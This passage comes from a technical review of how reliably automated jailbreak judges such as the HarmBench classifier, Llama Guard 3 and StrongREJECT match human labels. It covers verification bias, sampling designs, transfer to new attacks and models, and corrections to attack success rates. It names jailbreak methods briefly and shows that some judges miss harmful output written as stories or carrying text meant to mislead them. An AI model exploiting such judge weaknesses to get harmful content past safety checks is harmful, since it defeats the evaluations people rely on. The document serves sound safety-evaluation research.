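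| 90 harmful and 90 harmless, all flagged by judge A | 50% | 50% |

Balancing alone lowers agreement by about three points. Most of the drop comes from using judge A to select the outputs, because this discards all 9,573 harmless outputs it labelled correctly and keeps all 327 it mislabelled.

A different judge can score near 50% for the same reason. Suppose judge B has the same recall and false positive rate as judge A, and catches 90% of the harmful outputs that judge A flagged. If its false positives are unrelated to judge A's, it agrees with people on 93% of the balanced flagged sample. If it shares half of judge A's false positives, agreement falls to 70%, and if it shares 90% of them, to 50%. In all three cases, judge B agrees with people on 96.6% of the full 10,000 outputs. Agreement on such a sample therefore depends heavily on how much judge B's mistakes overlap with judge A's.

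*A Coin Flip for Safety* used this design, with the fine-tuned StrongREJECT model as judge A. StrongREJECT was not among the four judges tested, so none of them was bound to score 50%. But any false positives they shared with it pulled their scores towards 50%. The paper's results show that the four judges often fail on the same outputs as one another, and StrongREJECT probably shares some of those failures.

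The *HarmBench* classifier's 59% means that it flagged harmful outputs in the sample 18 percentage points more often than harmless ones. The classifier may have been unable to process these outputs properly, as the researchers believe, or StrongREJECT may have already removed most of the harmless outputs that the classifier would have recognised. The published figures fit both explanations. The classifier's 90.1% on Gao's nearly balanced set doesn't show which is correct, because those responses came from other attacks and target models, and no judge had filtered them.

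The low AUROC values have the same limitation. They rule out a badly placed cut-off as the explanation, but they compare harmful outputs only with harmless ones that StrongREJECT had flagged. If judge A gave one score to everything it flagged and a lower score to everything else, its AUROC would be 0.93 over the 10,000 outputs and 0.5 over the 417.

The near-chance agreement in *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore applies only to outputs that one judge had wrongly rated harmful or that were actually harmful. It does not measure how accurate the four judges are across all of an attack's outputs, which would have required labeling some of the outputs that StrongREJECT rejected. Skipping those outputs is a sensible way to find a judge's mistakes with less labeling, but it leaves out the ones the judge rejected correctly.

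### Why flagged outputs still matter

A good defense of the paper is that an attack success rate is calculated from flagged outputs, so a researcher who reports one needs to know how many of those were real successes. Correctly rejecting thousands of refusals doesn't reduce the number of false successes. People called only 21.6% of the flagged outputs harmful, and this figure doesn't depend on balancing or on any assumption about the rejected outputs.

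The invented example shows that both sides can be right about the same judge. Judge A agrees with people on 96.6% of all outputs, but 78% of the successes it reports are false. It would estimate that 4.2% of outputs are harmful, when the true share is 1%.

Adding a second judge wouldn't easily fix the results either. Suppose the *HarmBench* classifier also flags 60% of the harmful outputs that StrongREJECT flagged. If the 18-point gap holds before balancing, it also flags 42% of the harmless ones. Counting only outputs that both judges flag would then raise precision from 21.6% to about 28%, but lose 40% of the harmful outputs that StrongREJECT caught. With the same gap, precision would rise more if the classifier flagged fewer outputs of both kinds, but the paper doesn't report these rates.

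The 21.6% figure is the precision of StrongREJECT, not of the four judges in the comparison, and it applies only to this mixture of attacks, some of which sampled thousands of responses per request. Precision depends on how many of the outputs are harmful. With judge A's error rates, it is 22% when 1% of outputs are harmful and 96% when half are. A study that takes one response per request from a weakly defended model could therefore use the same judge and report few false successes.

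The design also gives no information about harmful outputs that StrongREJECT didn't flag, because human raters labeled only the outputs it flagged. The labels can therefore show which harmful outputs the other four judges missed only among those that StrongREJECT caught.

### Verification bias in medical testing

Medical researchers have studied the same problem for decades and call it verification bias. A biopsy can establish whether a patient has cancer, but it is invasive, so doctors mostly offer it to patients with a positive screening test. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans et al., 2022) explains that counting only the patients who had a biopsy overestimates the test's sensitivity (recall) and underestimates its specificity (1 minus the false positive rate). Labelling mainly flagged outputs therefore makes a jailbreak judge's recall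 and false positive rate both look too high.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a worked example with 500 invented patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients with a biopsy, sensitivity is 50 ÷ 55 = 91% and specificity is 35 ÷ 60 = 58%. The standard correction, which the statisticians Begg and Greenes proposed, takes the cancer rate among biopsied patients with each scan result and applies it to all patients with that result. Two thirds of the 100 abnormal scans gives about 67 cancers, and one eighth of the 400 normal scans gives 50. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 67 ÷ 117 = 57%, and the corrected specificity is 91%. The test misses many cancers but raises few false alarms, the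 opposite of what the uncorrected figures suggested.

For a jailbreak judge the correction is

recall = F × h_F ÷ (F × h_F + R × h_R)

where F and R are the numbers of outputs the judge flagged and rejected, and h_F and h_R are the shares that people call harmful in the labelled samples of each. It assumes that the decision to label an output depended only on the judge's verdict. Day and colleagues state this assumption and add the practical advice that follows from it: verify a random share of the negatives. If researchers pick the rejected outputs that look suspicious, h_R will be too high. If they label none, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, h_R is unknown and no formula can recover the recall.

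The correction can also fail when the random sample contains few missed cases. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%. They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% were verified. The true AUROC was 0.750, but the corrected estimates mostly ranged from 0.577 to 0.860. They compare this precision to that of a fully verified study with 100 patients.

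Jailbreak studies are at least as exposed to this problem because refusals are so common. Judge A in the invented example rejected 9,583 outputs, of which 10 were harmful. A researcher who labels a random 200 of them has about an 81% chance of finding no harmful output and reporting a recall of 100%. If the sample contains one, the correction scales it to 48 missed harmful outputs and gives a recall of 65%. The true recall is 90%, but a sample of 200 cannot produce that estimate.

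Verification bias often goes unnoticed. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals. An earlier review found that 26% of 145 studies had the bias without their authors recognising it.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* distinguishes two forms of this bias, partial verification, where some patients never get the reference test, and differential verification, where different patients get different reference tests. Hughes and colleagues read every output that their judge flagged but not the ones it rejected, which is partial verification. *JAILJUDGE* and HAJailBench used extra raters only where a person and a model disagreed, which is a kind of differential verification.

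### What each sampling design can estimate

A researcher with money for a few hundred labels has to decide which outputs to label. The table assumes that outputs within each group are chosen at random.

| Outputs people label | Available directly | Available after weighting | Not available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all outputs | all measures, though recall is imprecise if successes are rare | – | – |
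| Random sample without refusals | performance on the remaining outputs | agreement on all outputs, if the judge's verdicts on refusals are known | errors on the removed outputs |
| Only outputs the judge flagged | precision | – | recall, false positive rate |
| Equal numbers flagged and rejected | precision, share of rejected outputs that are harmful | recall, false positive rate, agreement | – |
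| Extra outputs near the cut-off | error rate in each score band | all overall measures | – |

Weighting means multiplying each group's result by that group's share of all outputs. It needs no extra data if the researcher has recorded how many outputs the judge placed in each group.

#### Excluding refusals

JailMeter-Eva contains no responses with refusal phrases, and the ten judges tested on it scored between 29.09% and 97.27%. If the 330 excluded responses were all failed jailbreaks and every judge would have rejected them, the scores on all 660 would range from about 65% to 99%. Under that assumption, excluding refusals doubled the gap between the best and worst judges. The wider gap helps in comparing judges, but the scores give little information about their agreement with human annotators on ordinary outputs.

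Excluding refusals from the sample can also hide a judge's main fault. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, at least 32 of OpenAI Moderation's 45 false alarms were refusals that mentioned bombs or other dangerous things. A filter for refusal phrases would have removed those and raised the service's precision from 22% to 50% or more, if all 13 of its correct detections stayed in the sample. Before excluding refusals, a researcher should check that the judge labels them as harmless.

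#### Oversampling near the cut-off

A judge is most likely to be wrong about outputs whose scores are close to its cut-off, so labelling those outputs reveals the most errors. Suppose 10% of outputs are near the cut-off and the judge is right on 70% of them, compared with 98% of the rest. If half the labels come from each group, raw agreement is 84%. Weighting each group by its share of all outputs gives 0.10 × 70% + 0.90 × 98%, or about 95%.

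*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* used a sample that over-represents outputs on which the judge errs. The paper reports how much the attack success rate would change if human labels replaced the judge's. These changes range from −3.4 to +7.2 percentage points across four conditions. The paper describes them as weighted, but they match the unweighted differences in the labelled sample. In the baseline condition, for example, people called 59.4% of the labelled outputs successes and the judge called 52.2% successes, a difference of 7.2 points. Either the weights coincidentally made no difference in any condition, or the researchers did not apply them. If they did not, the real changes are probably smaller than the reported ones, because the sample contains too many of the judge's errors.

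#### Equal numbers of flagged and rejected outputs

Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-as-Skill*, tested a guard for AI agents that load add-on instructions, some of them malicious. A judge read the record of each run and decided whether the attack had taken effect. To check the judge, people reviewed equal numbers of runs that it had labeled successes and failures. They confirmed 96% of the successes and all of the failures. The paper reports the average, 98%, as "balanced audit agreement". For another judge, which the researchers used to build their dataset, the corresponding figures were 88%, 100% and 94%.

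These averages give flagged and rejected runs equal weight, whatever their real proportions. The 96% estimates precision. The 100% is the share of the judge's failure verdicts that people confirmed, rather than recall, and Yang and colleagues warn that it does not imply an error rate of zero among all failures.

How much this matters depends on the attack success rate. The judge marked 48% of attacks on one model as successful without the guard and about 10% with it. Suppose people had checked 50 rejected runs in each condition and found no missed successes (the paper gives no sample sizes). At 95% confidence, up to about 6% of the rejected runs could still be successes. Recall would then be at least 94% without the guard but could be as low as 65% with it, because the judge rejects far more runs with the guard, and 6% of them is a large number compared with the few successes it found. A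 well-defended system can therefore need a larger audit than an undefended one.

#### Labelling for several judges at once

Researchers comparing judges can label every output that at least one judge flagged and a random sample of the rest. Day and colleagues analysed a screening study of this kind, in which 403 men had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommended a biopsy if any of the three was positive. Day and colleagues extended the Begg and Greenes correction by estimating the cancer rate separately for each of the eight combinations of results.

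Their data also show the method's weak point. Of the 221 men with three negative tests, only one had a biopsy, because a computer program had marked something on his scan. The correction therefore used one man, who was not chosen at random, to represent the other 220.

In Wan and colleagues' experiment, at least one evaluator flagged 122 of the 1,040 responses, including at least 45 of the 48 successes. Labelling these and a random 100 of the other 918 would have taken 222 labels, about a fifth of the number actually used. But if the 100 had contained no successes, up to about 27 could still have been among the 918, and the *HarmBench* classifier's recall could have been anywhere between 36% and 56%. Labelling the remaining 818 responses, nearly all refusals or other plain failures, removed this uncertainty.

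## Whether agreement carries over to unseen attacks and target models

A judge's agreement with human annotators can drop because researchers chose outputs that are harder to judge, or because the attack or target model produces responses unlike any used to build and check the judge. To tell these causes apart, researchers need a test that changes only the attack or the target model.

### What a fair test requires

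Suppose a judge agrees with people on 92% of the detective-novel chatbot's replies to the translator trick, but on only 80% of its replies to a new attack that asks for the ending as a poem. The poems may have confused the judge. But the second group of raters may have counted hints as spoilers, the second sample may contain fewer plain refusals, or someone may have run the judge's prompt on a cheaper model. To rule these out, a researcher needs:

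- attacks and target models that played no part in training, tuning or validating the judge
- the same judge in both tests, with the same underlying model, prompt and cut-off
- one written criterion for both sets of labels
- fresh human labels for the new outputs, on a sample chosen the same way as the old one

None of the tests that follow meets all four conditions, and the first is often hard to check. The *HarmBench* classifier dates from February 2024, so it cannot have been trained on later attacks. Prior exposure to the test data is harder to rule out for other judges. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested three judges released after the *JailbreakBench* labels and warn that some may have been trained on those labels or very similar data.

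The test also needs enough harmful outputs from each attack. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in recall from 90% to 80%, a researcher needs about 200 harmful outputs from the old attacks and another 200 from the new one. The whole *JailbreakBench* set contains 110 harmful outputs.

### Two judges on several sets

The *HarmBench* classifier and Llama Guard 3 are the easiest judges to track across studies because they are fixed models that several teams have run. The table combines results from earlier sections with three other sources: Mu; Eiras and colleagues; and *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks. Many of the rates are calculated from published figures.

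| Judge and outputs | Humans: harmful | Agreement | Recall | False positive rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***HarmBench* classifier** | | | | | |
| Its own validation set, rechecked by Gao | 45% | 90.1% | 97% | 16% | 0.80 |
| JailbreakQR (Mu) | 53% | 88.3% | 86% | 9% | 0.77 |
| *JailbreakBench* | 37% | 78.3% | 87% | 27% | 0.56 |
| Mei and colleagues' expert-reviewed set | 45% | 70% | 78% | 36% | 0.41 |
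| Wan and colleagues' GCG outputs | 5% | 97.4% | 56% | 0.6% | 0.65 |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety*, balanced | 50% | 59% | – | – | 0.18 |
| **Llama Guard 3** | | | | | |
| 100 *JailbreakBench* outputs (Eiras and colleagues) | 50% | 92% | 96% | 12% | 0.84 |
| Wan and colleagues' GCG outputs | 5% | 97.8% | 94% | 2% | 0.79 |
| Multi-turn outputs (Song and colleagues) | 84% | 81% | 81% | 19% | 0.47 |
| HAJailBench (Lin and colleagues) | about 29% | – | – | – | −0.01 |
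| *A Coin Flip for Safety*, balanced | 50% | 54% | – | – | 0.08 |

The *HarmBench* classifier does almost as well on JailbreakQR as on its own validation set, but performs close to chance in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The latter result is hard to interpret because another judge had selected the outputs.

The classifier's false positive rate ranges from 0.6% to 36%, largely because the datasets contain different kinds of harmless outputs. The harmless outputs in Wan and colleagues' sample were mostly plain refusals, while many in *JailbreakBench* and in Mei and colleagues' set resembled harmful answers. A false positive rate measured on one mixture of harmless outputs therefore does not carry over to another.

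Adding refusals does not change recall, so it cannot explain the fall from 97% to 56%. Most of the misses came from misinformation requests to one target model, Llama 3. Unseen attacks are not the main cause, because Wan and colleagues used GCG, which is older than the classifier. The 97% also overstated recall, because the labels used to measure it had been used to develop the classifier.

The criterion also changes from row to row. Mu counted partial answers as successes, while Mei and colleagues rejected harmful-sounding answers that were wrong. Llama Guard 3 follows Meta's list of hazards, but Wan and colleagues left that list out of its prompt. Lin and colleagues converted Llama Guard 3's safe-or-unsafe verdicts to a ten-point scale.

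Llama Guard 3's kappa of −0.01 on HAJailBench is so far below the 0.79 and 0.84 measured elsewhere that the set-up may be the cause. The judge may have given nearly every output the same verdict, for example because it classified the request, which is always harmful in HAJailBench, instead of the response. Lin and colleagues do not report the judge's error rates, which would show whether it flagged nearly everything or nearly nothing.

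### Six judges on two sets

In September 2026, Mu compared six judges on JailbreakQR and JailMeter-Eva. Mu ran the five that use a general-purpose model on the same uncensored 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, so differences between them reflect their methods. Mu ran the sixth, the *HarmBench* classifier, as released.

JailMeter-Eva comes close to a fair test of that classifier. Its target model, GPT-4o mini, and most of its attacks are newer than the classifier, including Crescendo and an attack that rephrases requests in the past tense. People outside the *HarmBench* team labeled the responses, although a positive label requires a complete answer, which the classifier's own criterion does not. The classifier came third of six on both sets.

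JADES came first and StrongREJECT second both times. Mu reports agreement, F1 and some of the false positive rates, which are enough to calculate the rest of this table.

| Judge and set | Agreement | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES, JailbreakQR | 92.3% | 91% | 5.8% | 95% | 0.84 |
| JADES, JailMeter-Eva | 95.2% | 92% | 3.9% | 87% | 0.86 |
| StrongREJECT, JailbreakQR | 89.5% | 88% | 8% | 92% | 0.79 |
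| StrongREJECT, JailMeter-Eva | 93.0% | 89% | 6% | 81% | 0.80 |

JADES and StrongREJECT, the two best judges, both had lower precision on JailMeter-Eva, which contains no refusals, because only 22% of its outputs are successes, compared with 53% in Mu's JailbreakQR figures. With unchanged error rates, the lower base rate would have reduced JADES's precision to about 82% and StrongREJECT's to about 75%. Their actual precision was higher because both had slightly higher recall and fewer false positives on JailMeter-Eva. For these two judges, the error rates don't support Mu's conclusion that responses without refusals are substantially harder to classify.

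This is the best evidence that a judge's accuracy can carry over. The two sets share only one attack, PAIR, and share no target models. Different teams labelled them, yet recall and kappa barely changed. However, the sets use different criteria, which could have raised or lowered the scores.

#### The same judge on a different model

JADES's agreement changed more when it was moved to another model than when it was moved to another set. Its developers, Chu and colleagues, reported 98.5% agreement on JailbreakQR, or 6 errors in 400 outputs. Mu reported 92.3%, or 31 errors, on what should be the same outputs, with the same cut-off. Mu also ran the model at temperature 1.0, so some verdicts could change if the test were repeated.

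The labels may have differed too. Chu and colleagues' figures imply that about 256 outputs were at least partly successful, but the agreement, F1 and false positive rate that Mu reports for JADES are consistent with only about 211. Mu's agreement and F1 figures for StrongREJECT and the *HarmBench* classifier also rule out 256. Mu describes the same rule for turning three labels into two, so it's unclear why the counts differ. Until someone explains this, the six-point drop can't be attributed to the model alone.

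JailMeter's agreement also dropped. It reached 97.27% on JailMeter-Eva in its developers' own test, but in Mu's comparison it ranked no higher than fourth on the same set, behind StrongREJECT at 93.0%.

#### No results for individual attacks

Mu set out to examine whether the judges behave consistently across attack families, but reports no results by attack. The sets are probably too small to measure this. JailMeter-Eva has 73 successes across the eight attacks Mu lists, or about nine each. A judge that caught eight of nine would have a recall of 89%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 57% to 98%. Even with stable totals, JADES could be missing half of the successes from one attack.

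### What one kappa for twelve attack conditions can hide

HAJailBench is much larger and covers plain requests and 11 attacks. Lin and colleagues used it to test a judge in which one copy of a model argues that a response is harmful, another defends it, and a third decides. They compared this debate method with the multi-agent method from *JAILJUDGE*, using the same underlying models for both. The table shows kappa against the human labels.

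| Underlying model | *JAILJUDGE* method | Debate method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.55 | 0.73 |

GPT-4o with a single prompt reached 0.76, although its scores had also helped determine which labels people reviewed. Google's safety classifier, ShieldGemma, reached 0.35 with 9 billion parameters and 0.05 with 2 billion.

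Lin and colleagues then ran both methods with Qwen3-14B on a *JAILJUDGE* test set. The debate method scored 0.68, down from 0.73 on HAJailBench, while the *JAILJUDGE* method scored 0.60, up from 0.55. Each method did about 0.05 better on its own developers' set, but the debate method scored higher on both. Its HAJailBench score may be partly inflated, because Lin and colleagues' preferred number of debate rounds, three, scored best on that set.

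These kappas cover all the attacks together, and some attacks succeed far more often than others, so a judge can score well by recognising the attack instead of judging the response. For example, a judge could ignore the responses and flag every output from the four most successful attacks. Its kappa would be zero within any single attack, but if each condition has the same number of outputs, its kappa across all the attacks would be 0.34, almost the same as ShieldGemma-9B's.

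Attacks leave traces in the responses, such as a fictional setting or a particular format, and a judge might partly rely on these traces to separate successful attacks from unsuccessful ones. It would then do badly on a new attack that produces the same format but fails more often. Separate kappas for each attack would reveal the problem, but Lin and colleagues publish only the overall kappa.

### The same judges on five target models

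Song and colleagues report how well two judges agree with human labels, separately for responses from each of five target models. Their benchmark contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, in which harmless-looking questions lead up to a harmful request. The judges were Llama Guard (their description fits version 3) and a GPT model with a prompt that closely follows the *HarmBench* criteria.

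The paper does not state the sample size or describe the raters. However, all the published rates are consistent with 149 outputs per target model, which is enough to calculate the base rates and recall.

| Target model | Humans: harmful | Llama Guard: agreement | Kappa | Recall | GPT judge: agreement | Kappa | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 90% | 77.2% | 0.15 | 81% | 13.4% | 0.01 | 4% |
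| Qwen3-8B | 94% | 79.2% | 0.12 | 81% | 14.1% | −0.00 | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 92.6% | 0.83 | 91% | 45.6% | 0.15 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 77.9% | 0.53 | 76% | 88.6% | 0.74 | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 93% | 79.2% | 0.34 | 78% | 91.3% | 0.54 | 92% |

Llama Guard's recall stays between 76% and 91%, but its kappa ranges from 0.12 to 0.83. Kappa is low for DeepSeek and Qwen mainly because human annotators found only 15 harmless outputs from DeepSeek and 9 from Qwen. The range is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of the unpredictable behaviour that *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes. Llama Guard flagged nine of DeepSeek's 15 harmless outputs, a false positive rate of 60% with a confidence interval from about 36% to 80%. Song and colleagues conclude that it marks many harmless answers as unsafe, but their evidence for two of the five models is only 14 outputs.

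The GPT judge is much less consistent across target models than Llama Guard. It caught about nine in ten harmful responses from the two commercial models but fewer than one in ten from DeepSeek and Qwen. In this sample, its verdicts gave attack success rates of 3% for DeepSeek and 87% for GPT-4.1 mini, while human annotators found 90% and 93%. Llama Guard's verdicts gave 79% and 72%.

The GPT judge checked against human labels may not be the one that produced the benchmark's main results. The main text lists GPT-4o-mini, but the human-agreement table lists GPT-4.1-mini. The GPT judge also counted 26.6% of first attempts on DeepSeek and 48.0% on Qwen as successes in the main results, but only 3% and 9% in the labelled sample. Sampling error cannot explain gaps that large. Llama Guard's rates for the same two models differ by at most about four points between the sample and the main results.

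Song and colleagues had also used Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini as judges when building the benchmark. They added a conversation they had generated only if it worked on at least three quarters of the combinations of target model and judge. The responses were new to Llama Guard, but its earlier verdicts had helped determine which conversations were included. That selection may have favoured conversations whose responses Llama Guard tends to flag, correctly or not.

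Two newer judges also disagreed. The attack success rate on DeepSeek was 73.5% according to Qwen3Guard and 43.9% according to OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Agreement varied by topic as well. On DeepSeek's responses, Qwen3Guard and the GPT judge agreed 22% of the time for unlicensed legal advice and 91% of the time for financial crime. Neither comparison includes human labels, so they show that some judges are wrong but not which ones.

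### Changing the style and keeping the content

A new attack usually changes several things about the responses at once. Eiras and colleagues isolated one, writing style. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless outputs from *JailbreakBench* and had a language model rewrite each as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. New human labels for the rewritten versions matched the original labels on 100, 99 and 100 of the outputs, respectively, so rewriting had barely changed how harmful people found them.

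The table gives the share of harmful outputs each judge missed, followed by the share of harmless ones it flagged. Each output accounts for two percentage points. WildGuard is a safety classifier with public weights.

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HarmBench* classifier | 12% / 22% | 14% / 16% | 24% / 20% | 36% / 14% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 50% / 10% | 48% / 10% | 52% / 8% | 70% / 4% |
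| Llama Guard 3 | 4% / 12% | 2% / 12% | 4% / 16% | 2% / 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% / 12% | 2% / 10% | 2% / 10% | 12% / 6% |

The story versions made three of the four judges more lenient. The *HarmBench* classifier missed 18 of the 50 harmful outputs instead of 6, while Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter.

Suppose two attacks both truly succeed 20% of the time, but one produces ordinary answers and the other produces stories. Given the classifier's error rates in the table, their expected measured success rates would be 35% and 24%, respectively. The 11-point gap would come entirely from the judge's errors. This can happen with real attacks, since DeepInception and similar attacks ask for fiction.

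The test meets more of the conditions than most tests do, because the content, criterion and judges stay the same. But it covers only 100 outputs and involves no new attack or target model. Stories that a language model writes on request may also differ from those an attack produces. Responses can contain text added to mislead a judge, which can cause errors even in judges that do well on ordinary outputs.

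*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* uses a similar design with images. The researchers put the harmful request in an image as text, then added a blank border, unrelated photographs or pictures related to the request. The judge, StrongREJECT run on GPT-4o-mini, had a kappa of 0.679 against one human annotator on responses to the plain image, 0.594 with the border, 0.579 with unrelated photographs and 0.496 with related pictures.

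The steady decline suggests that the judge does worse as the images become more complicated, but each kappa is based on only 58 to 69 outputs. The difference between the highest and lowest kappas is 0.18, with a standard error of about 0.15, so the decline could easily be due to chance.

The direction of the errors may matter more for the study's conclusions. In the labelled sample, the success rate based on the judge's labels was 7.2 points lower than the annotator's for the plain image and 3.4 points higher for the image with unrelated photographs. If those differences held generally, the judge would overstate the effect of adding photographs by about 11 points. The paper concludes that judge errors do not change its ordering of conditions, which is plausible because the largest measured effect is about 35 points. The sample is too small to support the stronger claim that the judge's errors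 are unrelated to the images.

### Held-out labels that describe the request

In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) appear to offer the largest test of unseen attacks and models. They trained encoders on the majority votes of seven automated judges. Encoders are small classifiers that read a whole text at once and take little compute to run. The team tested the encoders on 42,899 responses from four recent models, using requests from two benchmarks kept out of the training data.

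Each response in this test inherited the label of its request. Nobody labelled the responses themselves, though the paper describes the labels as human-adjudicated. If a model refused a harmful request, the expected answer was still "harmful", and a judge that classified the refusal as harmless would be marked wrong. The results therefore measure how well classifiers recognise harmful requests, and are not evidence about whether they agree with people on jailbreak outputs.

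The training data are more useful, because Jeon and colleagues report how closely the seven judges agreed on about 563,000 responses. Fleiss' kappa was 0.23 overall and 0.10 for decomposition attacks, which split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions and ask the model to combine the answers. When judges disagree this much, most of them can't be close to the human labels, whatever those labels would be. Different base rates could partly explain the lower figure for decomposition attacks.

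Jeon and colleagues then kept only responses that none of the seven judges flagged or that at least five did, which raised kappa to 0.81. This filter removed most disagreement by design, but responses that misled all seven judges would have stayed in the training data with the wrong label.

### Conversations, other languages and agents

In a conversation, harmful content may be spread over several replies. The chatbot might describe the murderer's job in one reply, the motive in another and only the initials in the last. The GPT judge's prompt in Song and colleagues takes one request and one response, so a judge given only the last reply would miss a jailbreak that succeeded this way. Raters who also read only the last reply would miss it too, and so agree with the judge. The raters in *Jailbreak Distillation* labelled the last response of each conversation, so the 98% agreement it reports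 doesn't show how often a judge misses such jailbreaks.

HAJailBench would allow a better test because it has human labels for three multi-turn attacks, Crescendo, X-Teaming and Actor. These attacks are among the more successful in the set, with 35% to 59% of outputs harmful, which is enough to measure recall. Lin and colleagues argue that debate helps most with such attacks but don't publish separate judge scores for them.

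*JAILJUDGE* has human labels in ten languages, but these are for responses obtained without optimised attacks. Researchers could use them to test whether a judge works in Vietnamese or Javanese, but not whether it works on attacks that switch language to get past safety training. *BanglaShield* compared two automated judges with each other on responses to Bangla prompts, which does not show how closely either agrees with Bangla speakers' judgements. Both of Mu's sets are in English.

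Attacks on agents raise a further difficulty because the judge has to decide from a record of actions whether an attack took effect. In *Defense-as-Skill*, people confirmed 96% of one such judge's success verdicts and 88% of another's, but they checked the two judges on different runs, so the gap could reflect the judges or the runs.

### Which statistics held up

Recall was the steadiest measure for the better judges. JADES and StrongREJECT had almost the same recall on two sets with mostly different attacks. Llama Guard 3 flagged between 76% and 98% of harmful outputs in every sample for which recall can be calculated, including all the rewritten styles and all five of Song and colleagues' target models. Recall is not available for its two worst results, on HAJailBench and in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Recall was unstable for the *HarmBench* classifier and for Song and colleagues' GPT judge.

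False positive rates, precision and kappa changed much more, often because the samples contained different kinds or numbers of harmless outputs. They must be measured again for each new mixture of outputs, even if the judge works as well as before.

The ranking of judges was only partly consistent across test sets. Mu's top three stayed the same on both sets, and the debate method beat the *JAILJUDGE* method on both sets where they were compared. But Llama Guard 3 did better than the *HarmBench* classifier on the *JailbreakBench* outputs and on Wan and colleagues' GCG outputs, and worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

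No study has measured a judge's recall and false positive rate on one group of attacks and then on attacks held back from the start, using the same raters and criterion for both. So it is unknown how much accuracy a judge loses on a new attack when nothing else changes. These studies also don't test whether a judge correctly measures the difference in success rate between two attacks, which is what most users of a success rate want to know. At least one of the attacks in the published MLCommons results has no human labels.

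Much of this would not require new labels. If HAJailBench has about the same number of outputs for each attack, seven of its attacks have more than 200 harmful outputs each. Five of these are newer than the *HarmBench* classifier: Crescendo, X-Teaming, Actor, a random-search attack and the past-tense attack. Running the classifier on all seven and reporting its error rates for each would show whether it does worse on the newer ones. The margins of error would have to account for the fact that all the outputs answer the same 100 requests.

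## Correcting attack success rates with a small labelled sample

A researcher who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the attack success rate calculated from its verdicts. Epidemiologists do the same when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The correction requires a sample of outputs with human labels, and the corrected rate can be very inaccurate if those outputs come from a different attack.

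### Two formulas

The simpler correction, which Gao recommends and *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses, is

corrected rate = reported rate × precision

This correction removes the false successes but doesn't add the successes that the judge missed. Gao acknowledges that it therefore can't correct for a judge's low recall. Qwen2.5-7B flagged about 8% of the *HarmBench* responses with a precision of 0.94, so the corrected success rate is still about 8%, while the rate from human annotators was 45%.

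The second formula accounts for both kinds of error. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models:

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate. The formula comes from solving the earlier equation for the expected ASR for the true rate. Its denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate.

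Gao's figures for the *HarmBench* classifier show how the formulas differ. The classifier had 97.4% recall and 83.5% precision, which imply a false positive rate of about 16% (84% specificity). Suppose a new attack truly succeeds 5% of the time and the classifier makes errors at the same rates on the resulting outputs.

- The classifier reports 0.974 × 0.05 + 0.16 × 0.95, or about 20%.
- Multiplying by precision gives 0.20 × 0.835, or about 17%.
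- Rogan-Gladen gives (0.20 + 0.84 − 1) ÷ (0.974 + 0.84 − 1), or about 5%.

The precision correction fails because 83.5% is the classifier's precision on a set in which 45% of the responses were harmful. When only 5% are harmful, the same error rates give a precision of about 24%, and 20% × 24% is 4.8%, close to the true rate. Precision must therefore be measured on outputs from the attack whose success rate is being corrected. Gao's paper makes this easy to miss because it describes the false positive contribution as "about 16%". That figure is the share of flagged outputs that were harmless (1 minus precision), which happens to match the false positive rate on this one set.

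*A Coin Flip for Safety* avoids this mistake by measuring precision on outputs from the attacks whose success rates it corrects. But it measures precision per output, while attack success rates are usually measured per request. If a judge flags five outputs for one request and each has an independent 21.6% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 70%, so multiplying the success rate by 21.6% would lower it far too much. Outputs for the same request are not independent, so the real chance is probably between 21.6% and 70%.

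### When the error rates change

The Rogan-Gladen correction gave the right answer in the example because the classifier's error rates stayed the same, but measured error rates for the same classifier differ widely between studies. The table shows the corrected success rate when the correction uses Gao's error rates but the classifier's actual error rates are those measured in other studies. The true success rate is 5% throughout.

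| Classifier's actual error rates on the attack | Reported rate | Rogan-Gladen with Gao's rates |
|---|---|---|
| As on the *HarmBench* validation set (recall 97%, false positives 16%) | 20% | 5% |
| As on *JailbreakBench* (recall 87%, false positives 27%) | 30% | 17% |
| As on Wan and colleagues' GCG outputs (recall 56%, false positives 0.6%) | 3% | −15% |

A reader who sees a negative success rate can tell that something is wrong, but would have no reason to doubt the 17% in the second row, which looks plausible.

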